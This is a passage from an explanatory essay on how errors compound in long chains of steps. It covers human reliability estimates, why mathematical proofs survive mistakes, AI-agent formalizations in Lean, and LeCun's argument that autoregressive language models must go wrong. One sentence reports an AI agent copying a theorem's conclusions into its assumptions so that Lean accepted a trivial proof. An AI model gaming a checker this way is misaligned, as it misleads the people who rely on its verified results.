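Researchers have also begun to measure the dependence that Swain and Guttmann had to guess. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, used records of students who ran a simulated reactor start-up. If c is now the share of runs with a first failure in which the next action failed too, solving THERP's formula for a gives

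a = (c − k)/(1 − k).

In eight example pairs of actions, a ranged from 20% to 100%, so every pair was above THERP's moderate level. But each estimate depends on only one or two runs in which both actions failed. Yang and Park also set k to 0.1%, SPAR-H's value for an action, although the students made far more errors than that. For example, the students got one step wrong in a third of all runs, and its estimated dependence on an earlier step was 53%. Setting k to one third for that step would lower the estimate to 30%. Yang and Park didn't use the observed rate because it may include some dependence, so the right figure is probably between 30% and 53%.

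In their analysis, errors were more closely linked when both actions used the same part of the display, which fits the handbook's rule about closeness in space. Errors were also more closely linked when the two actions required different kinds of thinking, which conflicts with the handbook's rule associating dependence with similarity. Yang and Park suggest that a diagnosis and the action based on it are often parts of one continuous task, so a wrong diagnosis carries over into the action.

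## Why do the conclusions of long mathematical proofs survive mistakes?

In simulator examinations, reactor operators failed about 1% of their critical tasks. Suppose a mathematician checking a proof also misjudges 1% of its steps. Avigad (2019) calculates in *Reliability of mathematical inference* that the chance of judging every step of a 400-step proof correctly is then under 2%. The proof of even a simple result about whole numbers can take thousands of steps when written out in full.

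The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that this problem affects even pure mathematics, which Laplace later thought was exempt. Hume granted that the rules of mathematics are certain, but people can make mistakes when applying them, so a proof deserves only as much trust as their record of applying the rules correctly. One of his examples is a long sum. Nobody is completely certain of the total, though it consists only of small additions. If each of those were certain, the total would be too, so even the small additions must carry some doubt. In the product rule, p^N can be below 1 only if p is below 1.

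Hume's further argument is easier to answer than the simpler one about long chains. He argued that our estimate of our own reliability may be wrong, that our estimate of that estimate may be wrong too, and that enough of these doubts would reduce any belief to nothing. That doesn't follow. If the first doubt removes 1/4 of a belief, the next removes 1/9 of what remains, the next 1/16, and so on forever, half the original belief is left. Our estimate of our own reliability can also be too low.

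The survival of these conclusions is especially hard to explain under the usual standard for a correct proof. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, quotes the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane's version, under which a rigorous proof is one that could be written out as a sequence of inferences from the axioms of set theory, each following a stated rule. By that standard, one bad inference invalidates a proof. Avigad accepts the standard and asks how mathematicians manage to meet it, since a published proof only sketches the full sequence. Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, replies that Avigad's observations about how mathematicians work do not weaken the case against the standard. *Epistemic Value of Proof* sides with the critics, arguing that a proof can be either valuable or formally correct without being both.

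A theorem may still be true even if its proof contains a mistake. Gwern observes in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that flawed proofs of true claims seem much more common than false claims. Zeilberger (2026) describes a typical case. Google DeepMind had translated one of Zeilberger's papers into Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. This translation, called formalization, exposed a faulty argument for one lemma, an intermediate result used to prove a theorem. The lemma was true, and its proof was easy to fix.

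### Theorems that were probably true anyway

Mathematicians don't choose statements to prove at random. By the time someone writes a proof, worked examples and similar results have often made the statement likely. Let π be the chance that it is true before anyone proves it. Suppose also that a flawed proof gets published u times as often when the statement is true as when it is false. Among published theorems with flawed proofs, the share that are true is

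πu / (πu + 1 − π).

If u is 1, the share of theorems with flawed proofs that are true is just π. For example, if mathematicians only try to prove statements that are 90% likely to be true, then 90% of the theorems with flawed proofs are true. That would explain why theorems survive, but it would also make long proofs nearly useless. At a 1% error rate per step, almost every 400-step proof has a flaw, so reading one would hardly raise anyone's confidence above the initial 90%.

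Proofs are stronger evidence than that if u is well above 1. With u = 10, the share of true theorems rises to 98.9%, and statements that started with a 50% chance of being true reach 91%. There is good reason to expect a high u, because a slip in the proof of a true theorem can usually be fixed, while a proof of a false theorem must contain a step that nobody can fix. Anyone who tries to fill in the details of such a proof should eventually get stuck.

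But readers don't always fill in the details, particularly when they already believe the result. Zeilberger suspects that the referees missed the faulty argument because they believed the lemma and read a bit too quickly. Errors are therefore more likely to go unnoticed in proofs of plausible statements, which are also the statements least likely to be false.

### Spare routes

Hume noticed that merchants don't rely only on their clerks' skill, because the structure of their accounts provides a further check. A proof's structure can also protect against mistakes. If two separate arguments lead to the same lemma, the lemma still has support when one of them fails.

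Viteri and DeDeo (2020) build a theory of mathematical belief on this idea in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*. The paper's first version, *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, compares one chain of 2k steps with two independent routes of k steps each. If each step has error rate ε, the chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^(2k), while both routes fail with probability (1 − (1 − ε)^k)².

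| ε = 1% | One chain of 2k steps fails | Both routes of k steps fail |
|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 18% | 0.9% |
| k = 100 | 87% | 40% |

A spare route helps a lot if each route is fairly reliable by itself, and much less if both are long. The routes also have to fail independently. A 1% chance of an error common to both would raise the failure rate for k = 10 from 0.9% to 1.9%. Such errors do occur. In *FormaTheoria*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalized a proof that uses two books with the same wrong letter in the same definition.

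### Mistakes that stay local

Nie and colleagues were working on parts of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification lists every finite simple group, and these are the building blocks of all finite groups. The researchers had AI agents find the relevant books and papers, translate them into Lean and prove each result there. Their last theorem rests on a network of about 30,000 definitions and theorems, and the longest chain in it has 458 links. To have a 90% chance of getting all 30,000 right, a person could make a mistake in at most one of every 290,000 or so definitions and theorems.

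The original authors made more mistakes than that. Among the examples that Nie and colleagues describe are these:

| Source | Error | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| A definition in two books, one by Bender and Glauberman and one by Peterfalvi | One letter names the wrong group | The agents got stuck, and a person worked out the right letter from a later proof |
| A lemma in Peterfalvi's book | It omits the condition that a certain number is odd | The number is odd where the book uses the lemma |
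| A theorem in Huppert's textbook | A factor appears in the wrong one of two conditions | The agents found counterexamples, and a person corrected the statement |
| A proof by Higman | A list has one item too many | The agents corrected it |

In the terms used earlier, the missing condition was inconsequential and the others were recoverable. Two of these statements, Peterfalvi's lemma and Huppert's theorem, were false as printed. Human readers may have hardly noticed, because someone who understands the argument reads the intended statement rather than the printed one. A computer doesn't understand the argument, so it has to be given the correct version.

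According to Avigad, Hamami explains such reading as a skill. Trained mathematicians know many patterns of inference, which they use to expand each step of a sketch into smaller ones. If they can do that, they can often rebuild a garbled step instead of depending on it. Avigad thinks a sceptic will want a fuller explanation of how background knowledge makes this process reliable enough.

Some gaps take much longer to close. Nie and colleagues recount that one case of the classification remained unproved for more than two decades after group theorists had announced the result. Aschbacher and Smith needed two volumes to settle it. Harada and Solomon later filled in another omitted case. Neither repair changed the list of groups, but the repairs can hardly be called local.

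### When a false result meets a known one

A false lemma has false consequences, and eventually one of them should contradict something mathematicians already know. This happens faster the more they use the lemma. In Nie and colleagues' network, over 6,000 entries refer to the most widely used definition. A serious mistake in that definition would probably cause problems almost at once, while a mistake in a lemma that nobody uses could go unnoticed indefinitely.

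A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) reports an error of the second kind. A reader sent a counterexample to a technical lemma in one of their papers, but the main theorem of that section stood because it didn't need the lemma. The paper had also misdescribed a key definition, on which all the later results in the section depended. Apparently neither the referee nor the reader who found the counterexample noticed. The mathematician believes this mistake can be fixed, though the repair is fiddly. Use alone didn't expose the more important error, perhaps because people worked with the definition they had in mind instead of the one in the paper.

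The conclusion of a proof does sometimes turn out to be false. In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a proof about a class of abstract structures called infinity-groupoids. Carlos Simpson argued in 1998 that the main result couldn't be true, but he didn't identify the faulty step. That left the matter unsettled, because the error could have been in his argument instead. Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, kept believing the result until he found the mistake in 2013.

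OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of which included some Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, three of the papers had been retracted by mid-November because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. Three out of roughly 400 papers without Lean code is under 1%, but that counts only the errors people had found in the first few weeks. The retracted results may also still be true, though nobody has proved them.

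### A network of beliefs

Viteri and DeDeo offer a different answer to Hume. They propose that each claim in a proof gains support from the claims it rests on and also from its consequences, if those look right, so readers don't come to believe a theorem by multiplying their confidence in its steps. Reasoning from a plausible conclusion back to its premises is a form of abduction.

They tested the idea on 48 proofs written with Coq, a proof-checking system like Lean. The proofs ranged from 40 to 174,597 claims. They stopped expanding most of the large proofs at the first level of detail that gave more than 10,000 claims. They also mapped five human-written texts by hand, including Euclid's *Elements* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In each network, links connect each claim to the claims it uses.

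A simulated reader then goes through the network:

1. The reader starts by marking claims true or false, with a mild bias towards true, such as 75%.
2. The reader picks a claim and looks at its neighbours, meaning both its premises and its consequences.
3. If most neighbours have the opposite mark, the reader changes the claim's mark to match them.
4. Otherwise, the reader changes the mark only with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − ε)/ε)^D), where D is the number of neighbours that agree minus the number that disagree.
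5. The reader repeats this until each claim has had about ten reviews on average.

Here ε is the chance of drawing the wrong conclusion from a single link. The formula in step 4 is the same as the chance that MAKER's vote picks the wrong answer when the winner needs a lead of D. Each extra agreeing neighbour therefore makes a claim much harder to dislodge:

| Lead D of agreeing neighbours | Change of mark at ε = 10% | Change of mark at ε = 1% |
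|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.0001% |

As the error rate of each link falls from 50%, where links carry no information, belief in the final theorem stays uncertain at first, then rises sharply at roughly 10%. Viteri and DeDeo call this an epistemic phase transition. At a 1% error rate, average belief in the theorem was above 99.9% for 21 of the 48 Coq proofs and at least 93.2% for the rest. It was 94.1% for Wiles's proof, which they mapped as 142 claims. Multiplying a 99% chance of being correct across 142 claims gives 24%, and across 10,000 claims it gives practically zero.

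Like the threshold in noisy circuits, the jump occurs because the number of paths between two claims can grow faster with distance than influence fades along each path. A belief can then affect the whole network. This can't happen in a chain, or in a tree with limited branching, because only one path connects any two claims. A decomposition tree therefore gets this benefit only if its branches reuse one another's answers. Mathematical proofs reuse results constantly. In the 48 networks, a small share of claims had hundreds of times the average number of dependent claims.

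Belief in a proof needs support from both deduction and abduction, and neither should dominate. In the Four Colour Theorem network (four colours are enough for any flat map), with a 10% error rate for deduction, belief in the proof grows as the reader trusts abduction more, until that trust reaches about 99%. Belief then declines, and is below 90% when trust in abduction is 99.99%. A reader who trusts abduction that much lets one doubt about the conclusion override all the support from the axioms.

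### Truth or only confidence?

The simulated reader becomes confident whether or not the proof is right. The rule in steps 3 and 4 depends only on whether marks agree, so a network full of false marks is as stable as one full of true marks. The reader usually ends up believing because of its initial bias towards belief. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that disbelief spreads just as easily, and that whole regions of a network can settle on false.

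MAKER's samples come from separate calls to a model, so their agreement is evidence as long as their errors are independent. The network of claims in a proof lacks this separation. Two neighbouring claims may agree only because each has already influenced the other, in which case counting their agreement as new support is circular.

Viteri and DeDeo warn that a theorem with an error in its logic could still have many plausible consequences, and that mathematicians might then come to believe it "incorrectly but explosively". Their data can't show how often this happens, because a computer had checked all 48 Coq proofs. They say finding out would require a comparable collection of invalid proofs. Their model explains well why mathematicians feel so sure of long proofs. How well it explains why they are right depends on how much outside evidence the links carry, for example from testing a consequence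 on a case where the answer is already known.

Some errors may also be more dangerous because of where they occur in Viteri and DeDeo's networks. A claim inside a densely connected cluster has many neighbours to support it, so an error there is probably repairable. But where a single claim joins two clusters, an error in that claim could invalidate everything beyond it. Viteri and DeDeo didn't check this against real errors, and the classification of finite simple groups is one place to test it.

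### Checking 15,000 pages by computer

On October 26, 2026, the company Axiom Math announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

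The classification survived despite many mistakes in the published record. Most of the mistakes the agents found were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions. Axiom also counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments, about one every 440 pages. If proofs of this size contain 34 such problems on average and the problems are independent, the chance that a given proof contains none is exp(−34), or about one in 600 trillion.

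The most serious problem was in the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which group theorists use in showing that no simple group is missing from the list. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the proof depends on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The error had gone undetected through forty years of use. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues prove it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

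This looks like an error at a bottleneck. The classification needed the theorem, whose published proof relied on the false assertion. The classification survived because the later steps depended on the theorem being true, not on how it was proved. Mathematicians cite a theorem's statement, so a new proof can replace the old one without changing any work that uses the theorem. Few other kinds of work allow this. A clerk who replaces a wrong subtotal, for example, has to correct every total that used it.

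Human readers had been finding errors in this field for decades. In *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues maintain a list of corrections to a later, reorganized version of the proof and thank 18 people by name for finding them. One of the first entries corrects a reference to the wrong book.

### What the computer can miss

A small program called the kernel checks that Lean code proves the formal statement exactly as written. It doesn't check whether that statement means what the mathematicians intended. In Nie and colleagues' project, an agent once copied a theorem's conclusions into its assumptions, which made the proof trivial, and Lean accepted it. The mistake was discovered when the theorem couldn't be used in a later proof that depended on it. In a trial with ten definitions and theorems, agents translated six correctly without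 review, nine after feedback from a reviewer, and all ten with what the researchers call a self-improved review rubric.

Mistakes like this are much less dangerous in the middle of a formal proof than in the middle of an ordinary one. If an intermediate statement is too weak, the kernel rejects any later step that relies on more than it states. People who rely on the proof then need to check only the final statement, the definitions it uses and the system that verified it. That reduces N from millions of steps to a handful, though the remaining ones matter a great deal. Xena points out that Lean's kernel has had a bug that could affect its results, and that AI-written code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. As of November 2026, nobody had run those tests systematically on OpenAI's papers.

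A formal proof can also bypass an error without exposing it. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's Lean proof with the papers behind it. Some of the Lean proof's intermediate results cover only the special case it needs. Asher found no confirmed mistake on either side where these results differ from the papers, but checking a special case doesn't show that the paper's general result is right.

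### Errors that nobody has found

All these cases come from errors that somebody noticed, so they may overstate or understate how often a flawed proof has a false conclusion. A counterexample can expose a false theorem, while a flawed proof of a true theorem may never cause any trouble, so the known errors may include too many false conclusions. But a false result in a paper that few people read may also go unnoticed, and neither authors nor journals gain much from looking for a counterexample.

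Completed formalizations are even more one-sided. A correct proof checker won't accept a proof of a false theorem, so a list of finished projects would contain only true theorems even if a tenth of the literature were false. The classification is true, so no number of errors in its proof could have overturned it. Its 34 problems therefore count as a single test of whether theorems survive mistakes, and an unusual one, since group theorists had spent decades looking for simple groups missing from the list.

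A better test would take a random sample of published theorems, try to formalize each one, and count how many attempts fail because the statement is false. Nie and colleagues' project comes closer to that than a list of completed theorems does, because they also recorded the faulty statements they found along the way. But they found many of their examples by going back through the agents' logs, and they say they may have missed some errors that the agents quietly fixed.

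## Is text generated one token at a time bound to go wrong?

The AI agents that wrote Axiom's 43.1 million lines of Lean run on language models that are autoregressive, meaning they generate text one token at a time. If a line averages ten tokens and any wrong token would ruin the result, even a 50% chance of success would require an error rate of about one in 620 million tokens. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has used the product rule since 2023 to argue that these models can't stay correct over long outputs.

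### LeCun's argument

Imagine all the texts a model could write in answer to a question as a tree that branches at every token. Correct answers take up a small part of it. The Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (roughly, "autoregressive language models always go wrong") reproduces posts that LeCun wrote after a debate at New York University in March 2023. Let e be the chance that any token the model generates leaves the correct part of the tree. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

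P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

LeCun acknowledged in these posts that training can make e smaller but said it can't remove the problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may also lower e, but the model still produces one token after another. LeCun concluded that solving the problem would require making language models non-autoregressive while keeping their fluency.

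A word is about 1.5 tokens by LeCun's figures for training data, so a 500-word page is about 750 tokens. If the per-token error rate e is 1%, the whole page will be correct about one time in 1,900. To have a 90% chance of being correct, the page needs an e of at most one in 7,100, and a 100,000-word book needs an e of at most one in 1.4 million.

LeCun's presentation of the argument has changed. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, called autoregressive models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and did not mention independence of errors. In an interview that same month (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that the formula assumes errors are independent and called this "a very strong assumption". LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, kept the word "doomed" but added "assuming independence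 of errors" above the formula. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides for an April lecture at Brown University, did not include the formula but still advised anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked whether training data might steer a model toward the truth, since it should contain more truth than error. LeCun answered with a second argument, about unfamiliar questions. He said developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of what people ask, because people ask similar things, but a prompt unlike anything in training can produce "complete nonsense". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens, while LeCun puts a typical training set at 3 × 10^13 tokens. Nobody will ever type most of those prompts, so the risk in practice depends on the share of real questions that are unfamiliar,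 which LeCun didn't estimate beyond the rough 80%.

### What the formula needs

A text leaves the correct part of the tree when no correct answer begins with the tokens written so far, so by definition it can't come back. LeCun's formula therefore doesn't need his caveat about independent errors if e is the hazard rate, meaning the chance of leaving at each token after staying correct until then. But as with any endless chain of steps, the chance of staying correct tends to zero only if the hazard rates shrink slowly enough that they add up to infinity.

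Generating text one token at a time doesn't by itself force the error rate above zero. The chain rule can split any distribution over texts into next-token probabilities, so a model with perfect next-token probabilities would never choose a token that rules out a correct text. The difficulty is computing those probabilities. A model may have to solve a whole puzzle to know whether the first move is safe, and it has a fixed amount of computation for each token.

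The value of e also depends on what counts as a correct answer. Suppose a model writes that 7 × 8 is 54 and then adds "no, 56". If an answer only has to end correctly, "54" did not leave the tree of correct answers. Hardly any token does until the model stops writing, because the model could still retract almost any false statement. If a correct answer may contain no false statement at all, "54" already made the answer wrong. The formula holds under both definitions, but e may be far smaller under the first. Counting a model's wrong tokens estimates e for text with no false statements, and this can be a very poor estimate of e for answers that only have to end correctly.

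Under the lenient definition, though, the formula is almost uninformative, because a correct continuation nearly always exists and the important question is whether the model will write it.

### Tokens and decisions

Critics object to treating the token as a natural unit of error. After a model has written "The capital of France is Par", it is almost certain to get the next token right. As in the key-token model, most of the risk may lie in a small share of the tokens.

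Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, writes that accuracy collapses with compositional depth, the number of operations that build on one another, rather than with the number of tokens. Miranda takes this from a 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues, which LeCun's slides cite in support of the exponential formula. Both uses are reasonable, because counting decisions instead of tokens doesn't by itself change the forecast of exponential decline. As with key tokens, a model avoids that decline only if the number of decisions grows more slowly than the text's length.

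### Texts that are different without being wrong

A question can have a huge number of acceptable answers. LeCun's definition allows for this, since e is the chance of leaving the whole set of correct answers. Some defenders of the conclusion use a different argument that doesn't allow for it. They point out that if a model's next-token probabilities differ at all from those of human writers, its texts become exponentially less typical of human writing as they get longer.

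The mathematics is right, but being untypical isn't the same as being wrong. Suppose that people choose "big" 60% of the time and "large" 40% of the time, and a model does the reverse. On average, each choice the model makes adds

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.081

to the logarithm of the odds that a machine wrote the text. After a hundred such choices, the odds have typically been multiplied by about 3,300. A statistician could identify the author with near certainty, although the text contains no mistake. Twice as many choices square the figure, and there is still no mistake.

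A stronger version of the worry is that the model has to continue its own unusual text, which resembles its training data less and less. Whether this raises the error rate has to be tested. In the self-conditioning experiments, earlier mistakes raised the error rate in many models, but those results don't show that harmless differences in style have the same effect.

### Noticing a mistake

A model can also correct itself. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, gave Llama 3 the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". It continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook. In other attempts it went along with the error and named Zuckerberg as head of some other technology company. The model seemed stricter when the prompt introduced a factual statement. This was an informal trial with a planted error, and Tsui's larger experiments suggest that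 models catch such errors much more easily than their own.

Even occasional correction means the chance of a right answer can rise as the text gets longer. The formula for flawless text can't describe this, because the probability it gives can only fall with length. If the model can't detect a constant share of its errors, the chance of a right answer again declines exponentially, though more slowly.

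### Reasoning before answering

Models that reason at length provide the clearest evidence against using the number of tokens as n. In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, a model could add up far more numbers in a single turn when it wrote out its reasoning. If every token carried the same risk, the extra tokens should have lowered accuracy.

Written reasoning helps because it replaces one hard step with many easy ones. The product rule still applies to the easy steps, but e can change when the model works in a different way.

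Part of this benefit comes from extra computation. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun complained that a model spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question. A model that writes more before answering can therefore compute more. LeCun's exponential formula includes the risk from extra tokens but leaves out this gain.

In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes LeCun calling chain of thought "a very, very inefficient way" of pushing autoregressive systems towards reasoning. In Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, an edited Chinese transcript of a lecture in September 2026, LeCun says the model produces far more tokens than the answer needs to compensate for the lack of reasoning while the network computes a single token. That may be true, but it is an objection to wasted computation, not support for the original argument that long outputs go wrong.

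LeCun's expectations about what these models could do have also shifted. In March 2024, his slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things autoregressive models are not good for. His April 2026 slides open with the question of why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun had predicted that systems able to plan their answers would appear within a few years and that their design would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models. Systems that reason before they answer did appear, but many write their reasoning token by token.

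### Adding a checker

Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time. Without correction, its chance of getting all of them right is about one in 10^46. Now suppose a program checks each step and the model can make up to five independent attempts at it. A step then fails only if all five attempts fail, which happens once in 100,000 times, so the whole proof succeeds 99% of the time even though the model still gets 10% of its attempts wrong.

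This calculation assumes a perfect checker and, as with voting, independent attempts. A checker such as Lean's kernel can also accept a valid step that does not help complete the proof, so the system must be able to go back and try another approach.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra of LeCun's formula but asks whether real systems behave that way. Miranda lists much the same three assumptions as those behind the product rule. Miranda proposes measuring how often a model with a checker succeeds at different output lengths, then comparing how well several error models fit the results, including LeCun's exponential formula, the two-state chain used earlier to describe recovery, and the simplest, a fixed success rate that doesn't depend on length. If the two-state chain fits better, the useful comparison is between autoregressive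 models with and without a checker, rather than between autoregressive models and something else. Miranda hasn't published any measurements.

The test could rule out LeCun's formula for a given system, but a good fit for the two-state chain wouldn't prove that the system recovers from errors. Consider these three cases:

- Every token has an error rate of 0.105%, and no error can be undone.
- Each token takes the text off track with probability 0.14%, or brings it back with probability 0.56%.
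- The model never errs on 80% of questions. On the other 20%, every token has an error rate of 0.7% and no error can be undone.

| Tokens | Constant rate | With recovery | Easy and hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 80% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 0.003% | 80% | 80% |

The last two columns agree at every length because both follow the formula 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.993^n. The third case closely resembles LeCun's second argument, in which training covers about 80% of questions and the rest get nonsense answers. A success rate that levels off would therefore count against LeCun's formula but could still support his complaint about unfamiliar questions.

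Running each question many times would separate the two explanations. If the model recovers from errors, every question that needs a long answer will fail in about 20% of its runs. If the questions differ in difficulty, the same 20% of questions will fail nearly every time and the others never will. Researchers could also pause each run halfway and see whether texts that had gone off track by then still end correctly.

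### Is it still a language model?

In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss systems in which a language model produces many candidate texts and a second network picks the best. LeCun says these are "no longer pure LLMs". This protects the original claim by limiting it to language models that work without a checker. A developer who wants long, correct outputs has no reason to prefer such a model to one with a checker attached.

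LeCun's alternative also relies on search. It uses a world model, which predicts how an action would change the state of the world. Given a goal, the system generates possible sequences of actions, predicts the outcome of each and chooses the one that comes closest to the goal, subject to safety constraints. It predicts an abstract description of the world that leaves out unpredictable details, rather than every pixel or word.

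Sawtell-Rickson objects that a world model also makes errors, which should accumulate over many steps too. The objection is fair, because LeCun's slides describe the world model as "applied auto-regressively", with each predicted state used to make the next prediction. LeCun's answer is to plan at several levels. Someone travelling from New York to Paris first plans to get to the airport and catch a plane, then works out how to get a taxi, and never plans the whole journey as a series of muscle movements. An eight-hour journey lasts 28.8 million milliseconds but involves only a handful of top-level decisions. The traveller can also replan if the taxi is late.

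This design reduces N in the product rule, compares whole plans before choosing one, and allows recovery during execution. All three are compatible with autoregressive generation. LeCun and the critics mostly disagree about how well language models can do these things, particularly whether a model trained on text can predict the physical world well enough to plan in it.

LeCun recommends energy-based models, which give each complete text a single score for how well it fits, but these models have their own difficulties. Miranda points out that turning such scores into probabilities means adding up a term for every possible text. For texts of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 10^4,699 terms. An autoregressive model needs only 50 million, because it compares 50,000 tokens at each of 1,000 positions. A search can compare scores without computing probabilities, but it still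 has to find a good text among all the bad ones, and the scores can be wrong. Miranda describes Lean's kernel as a hand-built scoring function of this kind, since it accepts or rejects a complete proof. Its scores don't have to be learned, but few other kinds of text have a comparable checker.

### Learning by imitation

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in text written by people, but when it generates an answer, it also has to build on its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The model is like a learner driver who has watched only perfect driving and has never seen how to steer back from the edge of the road.

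Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed the problem in 2010 for learners that copy an expert's actions. Suppose the learner errs with probability e in the situations an expert would reach. In the worst case, the first error takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and it gets everything wrong from then on. An error at the first of T steps then costs T mistakes, one at the second step costs T − 1, and so on. The expected number of mistakes is at most

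e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2,

so it grows with the square of the length. If the learner instead has error rate e in the situations it actually reaches, the expected number is just eT.

| Steps T (e = 0.1%) | Chance of no mistakes | Mistakes if all goes wrong after the first | Mistakes at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 90% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 368 | 1 |

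The chance of a flawless run is the same in both cases if errors at the steady rate are independent. Ross and Bagnell's result therefore concerns how much damage follows the first mistake, which LeCun's formula doesn't address. The result supports the weaker claim that a model trained only to imitate people may handle its own errors badly.

The learner can get the steady rate by acting for itself while an expert records what it should have done in each situation it reaches. The learner then trains on those corrections and tries again. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon developed this method in 2011. Its advantage depends on mistakes being repairable. If recovering from a mistake takes at most u steps, the learner loses at most about ueT steps in total. But if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u is as large as T, and the loss again grows with the square of T.

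For language models, a full version would need people to write corrections to a vast number of faulty machine-written texts. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output, but takes less human work. In the conversation with LeCun and Manyika, LeCun describes how a system can run its own programs or check its own proofs, then adjust itself to make good outputs more likely. A model trained this way is trained on outputs that contain its own mistakes. But a score for the whole output gives it much less information than an expert's correction at every step, and for most kinds of text a person still has to supply the score.

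### Whole demonstrations

Dylan Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that quadratic growth isn't inevitable even for pure imitation. A simple case illustrates why. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner chooses among M possible strategies, one of which is the expert's. It picks any strategy that matches all of n complete demonstrations. A strategy that departs from the expert at some point in a fraction δ of runs matches all n demonstrations with probability (1 − δ)^n. The chance that any strategy at least this bad survives is therefore no more than M(1 − δ)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

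δ ≈ ln(20M)/n.

With a million strategies and 10,000 demonstrations, the learner departs from the expert in at most about 0.17% of runs, with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't depend on T, the number of steps in a run. Longer demonstrations contain more steps that can reveal a bad strategy, so the error rate per step falls in proportion to 1/T. LeCun's formula then gives a nearly constant probability of a run without errors, because (1 − c/T)^T stays close to exp(−c) when c is fixed and T is large.

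This result weakens the assumption that e stays the same as texts get longer, but it holds only if one of the strategies is exactly right, the number of strategies doesn't grow with length, and the demonstrations are as long as the runs the learner will face. The guarantee is also of little practical use for a large network. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so getting δ down to 1% by this formula would take about 1.1 trillion complete demonstrations. Networks learn from far fewer examples than such counts suggest, but this calculation doesn't explain why.

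### Continuous actions

In 2025 Max Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors can grow exponentially when a learner's actions are continuous quantities, such as the angle of a robot's joint. A learner can choose exactly the same token as an expert, but the angle it sets will always be slightly off. If each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1, a deviation of a hundredth of a millimetre grows to about 14 centimetres after 100 steps.

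Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can grow this way even when the physical system damps out disturbances and the expert moves smoothly. The result applies to learners that train only on the expert's demonstrations and respond smoothly, without randomness, to the current state alone. Learners can avoid this growth if they use their history, make abrupt or random choices, or train on demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations.

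This helps LeCun's case that imitation is a poor way to train robots. It doesn't carry over directly to text, because choosing a token rounds off small errors. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 85% when it should be 90%. If the model always picks the most likely token, it still picks the right one, and the next step starts from exactly the right text. If it instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, small errors sometimes change the text. LeCun's world models pass continuous descriptions from one prediction to the next, without this rounding. Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem covers only imitation, but small errors could grow in planning for a similar reason.

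### What long outputs show

The strong claim is that no autoregressive model can stay correct as its outputs get longer. No finite experiment can refute this, because any constant error rate above zero makes an error almost certain in a long enough output. The same would be true of a person who writes without rereading. As a practical forecast, the claim depends on how long outputs can get before errors become likely. Miranda suggests that the leading companies have used more data, computation and training to lower the error rate until models can handle the lengths their users need. Miranda's indirect evidence is that in 2022 a person had to supervise nearly every step a model took, while in 2026 tasks of many steps are routine.

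On the addition task, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error in 9,750 steps, which gives a rough idea of how low e can be. If it wrote only ten tokens per number, it made at most about one fatal error in 97,500 tokens. Addition is a narrow task, but GPT-5 did it without an outside checker.

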